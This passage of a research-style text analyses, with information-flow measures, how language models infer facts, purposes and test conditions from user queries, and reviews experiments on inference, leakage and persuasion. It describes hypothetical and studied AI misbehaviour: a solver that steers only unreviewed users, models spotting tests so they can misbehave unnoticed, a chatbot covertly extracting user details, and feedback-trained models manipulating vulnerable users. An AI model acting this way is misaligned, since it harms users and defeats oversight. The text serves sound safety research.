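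As a compromise, the operator can specify which fact matters but leave the payoffs open. Suppose the operator is confident that any serious harm depends on whether someone will review the design. Combining the other two purposes, in their present proportions, gives a channel with two rows.

| | Chance of "bare" in format A | Chance of "bare" in format B |
|---|---|---|
| Design built without review | 0.1 | 0.5 |
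| Either of the other purposes | 0.633 | 0.633 |
| Sum of column maxima | 1.53 | 1.13 |

Format A now has the higher bound. This agrees with the steering calculation but doesn't use that calculation's payoffs. For any solver whose non-negative payoffs depend only on whether a design goes ahead without review, reading a query in format B adds at most 13%. If the operator is wrong and the solver cares about the difference between exercises and reviewed products, the original limit of 1.8 still applies.

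## What language models have inferred about people, and what the knowledge was worth to them

The figures for formats A and B are invented, but experiments with language models have measured similar quantities. The rate at which a model correctly guesses a fact about someone whose text it has read is a posterior g-vulnerability. The difference between what a model achieves with and without facts about a person estimates additive leakage. Few studies measure both. Most inference experiments don't test what the model could do with its guesses, and most persuasion trials give the model facts about the person instead of having it infer them.

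### Personal facts from ordinary writing

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) reports an early large test of inference. Nine language models read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guessed eight facts about each user: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The models made three ranked guesses at each fact. GPT-4, the strongest model, was right with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its three guesses 95.2% of the time. The first figure uses the identity gain function, and the second uses the k-tries gain function with k = 3.

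The clues can be slight. In one of the paper's examples, a commenter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the commenter is in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

GPT-4 guessed users' sex correctly 97.8% of the time and their location 86.2% of the time. Calculating leakage also requires the chance of guessing correctly before reading the comments. If half the users were women, a blind guess at sex would be right half the time, so the comments leaked 0.97 bits. If 2% of users were in the most common location, the comments leaked about 5.4 bits about location, even though GPT-4 was less accurate there. Accuracy within three guesses also reveals little when a fact has few possible values. About a quarter of the scored labels concern sex, and if the list of options has only two entries, three guesses will always include the right one.

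Staab and colleagues labelled the profiles themselves and scored the models only on the 1,066 labels they were at least quite certain of, out of a possible 4,160 (eight facts for each of 520 users). GPT-4's 85.5% success rate therefore applies only to the quarter of cases in which a careful human reader could already find an answer, and its success rate on the rest is unknown.

Later tests give broadly similar results. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 synthetic conversations and guessed at 2,166 personal attributes. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. But these figures cover only the 43% of listed attributes for which it offered guesses. If the blanks counted as wrong, its first-guess accuracy would be about 33%. An analyst using a gain function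 would have to decide how to score the blanks, because the function must assign a payoff to declining to guess, even if that payoff is zero.

*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) instead scores free-text answers with a gain function that gives partial credit. Another language model judges each guess, which earns 1 if it is precise, 0.5 if it is less precise and 0 if it is incorrect.

GPT-4 can still infer personal details from text after the obvious clues are deleted. Staab and colleagues ran a commercial anonymising tool over the Reddit comments to take out places, dates, ages and organisations. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%, and it fell no further because dialect and context remained. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on labels where users had stated a fact outright, compared with about 8 on the hardest labels.

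They also simulated a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to find out the user's age, sex and location. Other copies of GPT-4 played 20 users and were told not to reveal these facts, but the chatbot still got 59.2% of them right over 224 conversations. A solver that may ask clarifying questions can draw out information in the same way, unlike one that only receives problems.

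### Observers who have learned the channel

Quantitative information flow assumes that the observer knows the channel, but the models in these tests had no training on how people with each attribute write. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such training can add. In its experiments, an outsider tries to learn what is in a model's *context*, the text available to the model while it answers, which may include stored facts about its user. Information therefore leaks from the model to the outsider, whereas a solver learns from its user.

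The attack is described as a *predicate inference game*. A challenger draws a model and a context at random. The attacker sends the model prompts, reads the responses and guesses whether the context has a certain property. The attacker's score is a gain function for a yes-or-no property.

In one version, Claude Opus 4.6 carried out routine tasks with 15 randomly selected memories about one user in its context. The attacker had to say whether each memory was in that context. Fairoze and colleagues compared a small model they had trained on such outputs with a large model that looked only for explicit mentions.

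| Attacker | Detects a memory that is present | Wrongly reports one that is absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the outputs | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |
| Large model looking for mentions | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |

The trained model could sometimes detect a memory that the text never discussed. The value of its verdicts depends on the prior probability that a memory is present. If that probability is one half, following the verdicts raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.50 to 0.66. If it is below a third or above about 65%, always giving the more common answer works at least as well, so the verdicts leak nothing under this gain function.

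A solver that had handled thousands of queries and learned which users built what would be more like the trained attacker. Results for off-the-shelf models therefore probably underestimate how well such a solver would do.

The same experiments suggest that trying to hide information can reveal it. Fairoze and colleagues put a secret number in each model's context and asked the model for harmless things such as lists of random numbers. From these lists, a trained decoder recovered two-digit secrets perfectly for two of the eight models, apparently because a model protecting a number avoids producing it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder's accuracy per digit rose from 5%, no better than chance, to 64% when a long, emphatic confidentiality policy replaced a one-line request. Users who avoid mentioning what they are building might similarly reveal it by what they leave out.

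### Recognising a test

Language models also infer from queries alone whether their purpose is to test the model. A solver could use this to misbehave only where nobody would notice, much as the steering solver in the running example would benefit from knowing which designs engineers will check.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a systematic study by Needham and colleagues (2025) of how models distinguish tests from real use. It also cites work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 read transcripts of tests for dangerous behaviour, recognised them as tests and often identified their exact purpose. Correctly identifying a test's purpose is stronger evidence of knowledge than recognising that it is a test, because a yes-or-no guess is more likely to be right by chance.

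For *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probe's AUROC at the best layer was above 0.7 for all six models. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one.

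AUROC also corresponds to a gain function. Suppose an observer receives one test prompt and one non-test prompt in random order, and earns 1 for correctly identifying the test. Guessing blindly earns 0.5 on average. An observer with an AUROC of 0.7 earns 0.7 on average, so the additive leakage is 0.2 and the multiplicative leakage is 0.49 bits.

The researchers' probe, rather than the model, makes this guess. The result shows that the information is present inside the model and fairly easy to extract, but the model may not use it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the ability to detect tests grows with model size according to a power law, in model families including LLaMA 3.1, Gemma-3 and Phi-3. If that trend holds, evidence from small models will understate what a large solver could infer about its queries.

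### What a request is for

When a user's AI agent calls an outside tool, for example to book travel or look up a medical fact, the tool's owner sees the call but not the user's original request. In *IntentMiner*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to reconstruct the request from the tool's documentation, the details of the call and the result. Their data came from a synthetic collection with 1,043 dialogues that use tools. They scored the reconstructions in three ways, which amount to three gain functions.

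| Model | Judged to match the user's intent | Similarity of wording | Names and places recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.855 | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.844 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.836 | 0.775 | 0.754 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.832 | 0.806 | 0.810 |
| Claude-3.5 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.781 |
| Qwen3 | 0.732 | 0.763 | 0.813 |

The intent-matching score averages yes-or-no verdicts from three other language models acting as judges. Similarity of wording is a distance-based gain function, and the last column gives partial credit for each name. The models' ranking depends on which score the analyst uses. Qwen3 ranks last for intent but second for names and places, while Llama-3.1 ranks third for intent and last for names.

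These scores overstate what the models learned about users' purposes, because they measure how well the models inferred the request, and a tool call often repeats most of it. A call that asks for heart-healthy food and lists the user's blood pressure leaves little to infer about the request. The tool's owner would still have to infer why the user made the request.

*MosaicLeaks* (2026) defines a graded score for a similar attacker, who sees only an agent's web searches and tries to work out the research task behind them. A guess scores 1 if it is useless, 2 if it identifies only the company or topic, 3 if it recovers fragments of the task, 4 if it recovers one complete question and 5 if it recovers several. An analyst who averages these scores assumes that going from nothing to the topic is worth as much as going from one question to several, but an attacker who trades shares might get most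 of the value from the company's name.

### Formal problems

Most of this evidence comes from text people wrote freely or from requests in everyday language. A solver in a restricted domain receives a formal problem, which might reveal much less about the user. Two recent studies come closer to that case.

In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) used 100 planning problems, written in a formal language, from each of five domains. In the *Blocksworld* domain, a robot rearranges blocks, and each goal is a fact such as "block 5 is on block 1". They gave a language model only some of a person's goals and asked it to name them all. They also gave it the plan the person expected the robot to follow, and the separate descriptions of the problem that the person and the robot worked from.

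Results varied widely. In a planetary rover domain, Qwen3.5-27B named 75% of the hidden goals and got the exact set in 56% of the problems. In a satellite domain, Gemma-4-26B named 30% of the hidden goals and got the exact set in 8% of the problems.

The percentage of goals named gives partial credit, while the exact-set score requires every goal to be right, so two models can be close on the first and far apart on the second. In Blocksworld, Gemma named 65% of all the goals and Mistral-Small-24B named 63%. But Gemma got the complete set right 13% of the time and Mistral only 3%, because 82% of Mistral's answers included goals the person did not have. The percentage of goals named does not penalize false goals, but a solver that acted on them would do worse.

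Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models ask questions, which another language model answered on the person's behalf. For Gemma in Blocksworld, the share of problems with a complete and correct set of goals rose from 13% to 42%. But for Qwen in the rover domain it fell from 52% to 37%, and both models added false goals more often than before. The improvement is hard to interpret because the answers often just listed the goals.

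A person's plan is a strong clue to their goals, but a solver would not normally have it. For example, someone who expects a rover to calibrate its camera probably wants a photograph. Users who attach their own attempt at a solution give the solver a similar clue.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Without Telling*, come closest to the solver's position. A small language model on the user's device needs help from a larger one in the cloud, and tries to get it without revealing what the user is doing. In their main example, a public-health authority has to divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. The small model can put this to the large one in several ways:

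- as it stands, or with the names and numbers taken out
- among decoy queries about other things
- as abstract mathematics, with "demand groups" for hospitals and "resource types" for supplies
- as a different story with the same mathematics, such as allocating computer chips to jobs
- as a different mathematical problem with an equivalent solution, here a search for the cheapest path through a graph, which the small model can also present as a story about routing data through a network

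Each of these is a query format. The small model keeps the key that turns the answer into a solution to the original problem.

Wang and colleagues tested the formats on 100 tasks, including budgets, logic puzzles and programming, with three small models. They asked the large model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, to guess the *context* of each task (the real-world setting) and the *operation* (the calculation or decision the user needs). The table shows how often its first guess was right, as a range across the three small models.

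| What the large model saw | Context | Operation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | 94–98% | 95–99% | 95–98% |
| Names and numbers taken out | 93–96% | 95–99% | 93–96% |
| Real task among 20 decoys | 3–8% | 18–30% | 3–4% |
| Same problem as abstract mathematics | 1–3% | 48–49% | 0% |
| Same mathematics, new story | 0% | 31–59% | 0% |
| Different mathematics | 1–3% | 1–2% | 0–3% |
| Different mathematics, new story | 0% | 0% | 0% |

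Every row uses the same tasks, so the large model starts from the same prior in each. If it guesses as well as possible, the difference between two rows equals the difference in their additive leakage, which can be calculated without knowing the prior. Removing names and numbers reduces the leakage by at most three percentage points, while turning the task into abstract mathematics reduces the leakage about its setting by more than 90 points.

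This supports the idea that a solver restricted to mathematics would learn little about its users from any one problem. With this protection, users still got a correct solution to every subtask in every format. However, the formats with a new story averaged between 5.6 and 7.2 rounds of consultation, instead of one, and used about three to five times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

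The 100 tasks came from ten families of ten, so an observer who knew the families and guessed without reading the query could expect to identify some of the settings by luck. A score of zero therefore suggests that the new stories misled the large model as well as hiding the truth from it. A solver that knew its users disguised their tasks would discount the stories and might look for traces of the original problem, as the trained attacker did in the experiments by Fairoze and colleagues.

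A task's context also differs from its purpose in the running example. The large model might recognise every question about the stress in a beam and still be unable to infer whether the user is a student or a builder. The experiment doesn't test whether the model can make that distinction, which is the one that mattered to the steering solver.

### Persuasion with and without personal facts

A trial can estimate the value of personal facts by giving them to a persuasive model for a random subset of participants and withholding them for the rest. If the payoff is the average change in people's opinions or donations, the difference between the groups estimates additive leakage. The estimate is a lower bound if the model does as well as it can without the facts, because a model that uses the facts poorly will produce a smaller difference than a skilled one would. If the model's generic message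 is weak, the trial will overstate what the facts are worth.

Salvi and colleagues (2025) produced the most striking result, an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion, but this figure probably combines the effect of GPT-4's knowledge of its opponent with the effect of its debating skill. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports the increase as relative to a persuader without personal data, which would make it an estimate of leakage. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) and *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) both say that GPT-4, given demographic facts about its opponent, outperformed human debaters, and *LLM-Generated Ads* puts its success rate at roughly two-thirds. Raising even odds by 81.2% gives a success rate of 64.4%, so the two figures probably describe the same contest with humans.

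Trials that change only the information about the person seem to find less benefit. *Sensed but Not Told* notes that other large studies found little benefit from tailoring messages to individuals when the generic prompts were already strong. *LLM-Generated Ads* cites a study in which GPT-4 matched professional political campaigners but gained little on average from adapting its messages to the audience.

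In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model some participants' initial opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their explanations of those opinions in its prompt. In another study, they trained models on conversations, about half of which included these facts along with the participant's age, gender, education, party, political knowledge and trust in AI. They also gave the facts to a reward model, which scores possible replies, in a random half of cases.

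| Trial | What the model knew | Comparison | Does the difference estimate leakage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographic facts | Human debaters | No, because the persuader changes too |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Opinions, reasons, demographic and political facts | Models without these facts | Yes |
| *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) | True or false facts about the recipient | Generic appeals | Yes |
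| *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* | Demographic facts and political values | A neutral text | No, because a generic argument might also beat a neutral text |

The form of the trial could also explain some of the disagreement. In a conversation, a model given no personal facts can pick some up from what the participant writes, so the comparison measures only what the questionnaire adds. With a single written message, the model can't learn facts this way, and those from the questionnaire could be worth more.

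For donation appeals, the gain function can be the money raised. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second of two studies but not in the first. The paper suggests that the messages in the second study came from writers who had more in common with the recipients. In both studies, appeals personalised for a different sort of person than the recipient did worst.

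That last result matters because a solver has to infer its facts and will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that a well-matched appeal raises the average donation by 30 cents and a badly matched one lowers it by 50 (both figures are invented). Tailoring then increases donations on average only if the guess is right more than 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%, of the time. A model with a first-guess accuracy of 76.5% would tailor its appeals, but one that could identify the setting of a mathematical problem only 3% of the time would not, and so would gain nothing from the query.

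Persuasion trials usually give the model accurate information about the person, so they measure something closer to the value of perfect information. If the model uses inferred facts no better than facts it is given, the measured difference is an upper limit on what inferring them could add.

The choice of payoff also matters here. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments in which chatbots with different personalities asked for charitable donations, using more or less emotional language. These changes affected people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on whether they donated. A solver rewarded for being trusted would have gained from adapting its style, while one rewarded for donations might not have.

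There is also little evidence on personalisation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed explicitly used personalisation, and most relied on simplified tests such as rating a single message.

An average over everyone can also hide a large effect on a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. This resembles the steering solver, which leaves most users alone. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how easily a model could find vulnerable people among real users, but it shows that ordinary training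 for approval can produce such a policy.

### An experiment with a solver

No study described here covers every step from a technical query to an inferred purpose to a payoff. To cover them all in one experiment, researchers could recruit students, engineers whose work is reviewed, and people who build things without review, and confirm each person's purpose separately. Participants would each bring their own structural problem and be randomly assigned to submit it in format A or format B.

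The solver would first give a probability for each purpose, and the researchers could use these probabilities to calculate its score under any of the gain functions for guessing. They would need two versions of the solver, one off the shelf and one trained on earlier queries with known purposes, because only the second would have learned the channel. A third version, trained only on science and mathematics, would test the proposal behind STEM AI. The language models in the experiments above had already learned a great deal about people from general text before they received any queries.

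To measure the payoff, the researchers would give the solver a harmless preference, for instance between two equally good and equally priced brands of bolt. It would score 1 if the user adopted its choice without a check and lose 0.2 if it steered a user whose design somebody checked or nobody built. Chance would assign each query to one of three conditions:

| What the solver sees | What its average payoff estimates |
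|---|---|
| The problem in a standard form that hides the user's wording | Prior g-vulnerability |
| The query as the user wrote it | Posterior g-vulnerability |
| The query and the user's true purpose | Payoff with perfect information |

The second average minus the first would give the additive leakage, and the third minus the first would give the most that any query format could add. If the standard form didn't hide the purpose well, the measured leakage would be too low. The researchers could also record what happened to each user, since the solver's gain may not predict the user's loss well.

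The experiment would have to be fairly large. In the running example, reading a query in format A is worth only 0.024 to the steering solver, while the solver's payoff varies across users with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Even if the solver left everyone alone in the first condition, the second condition would need about 1,400 users for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.
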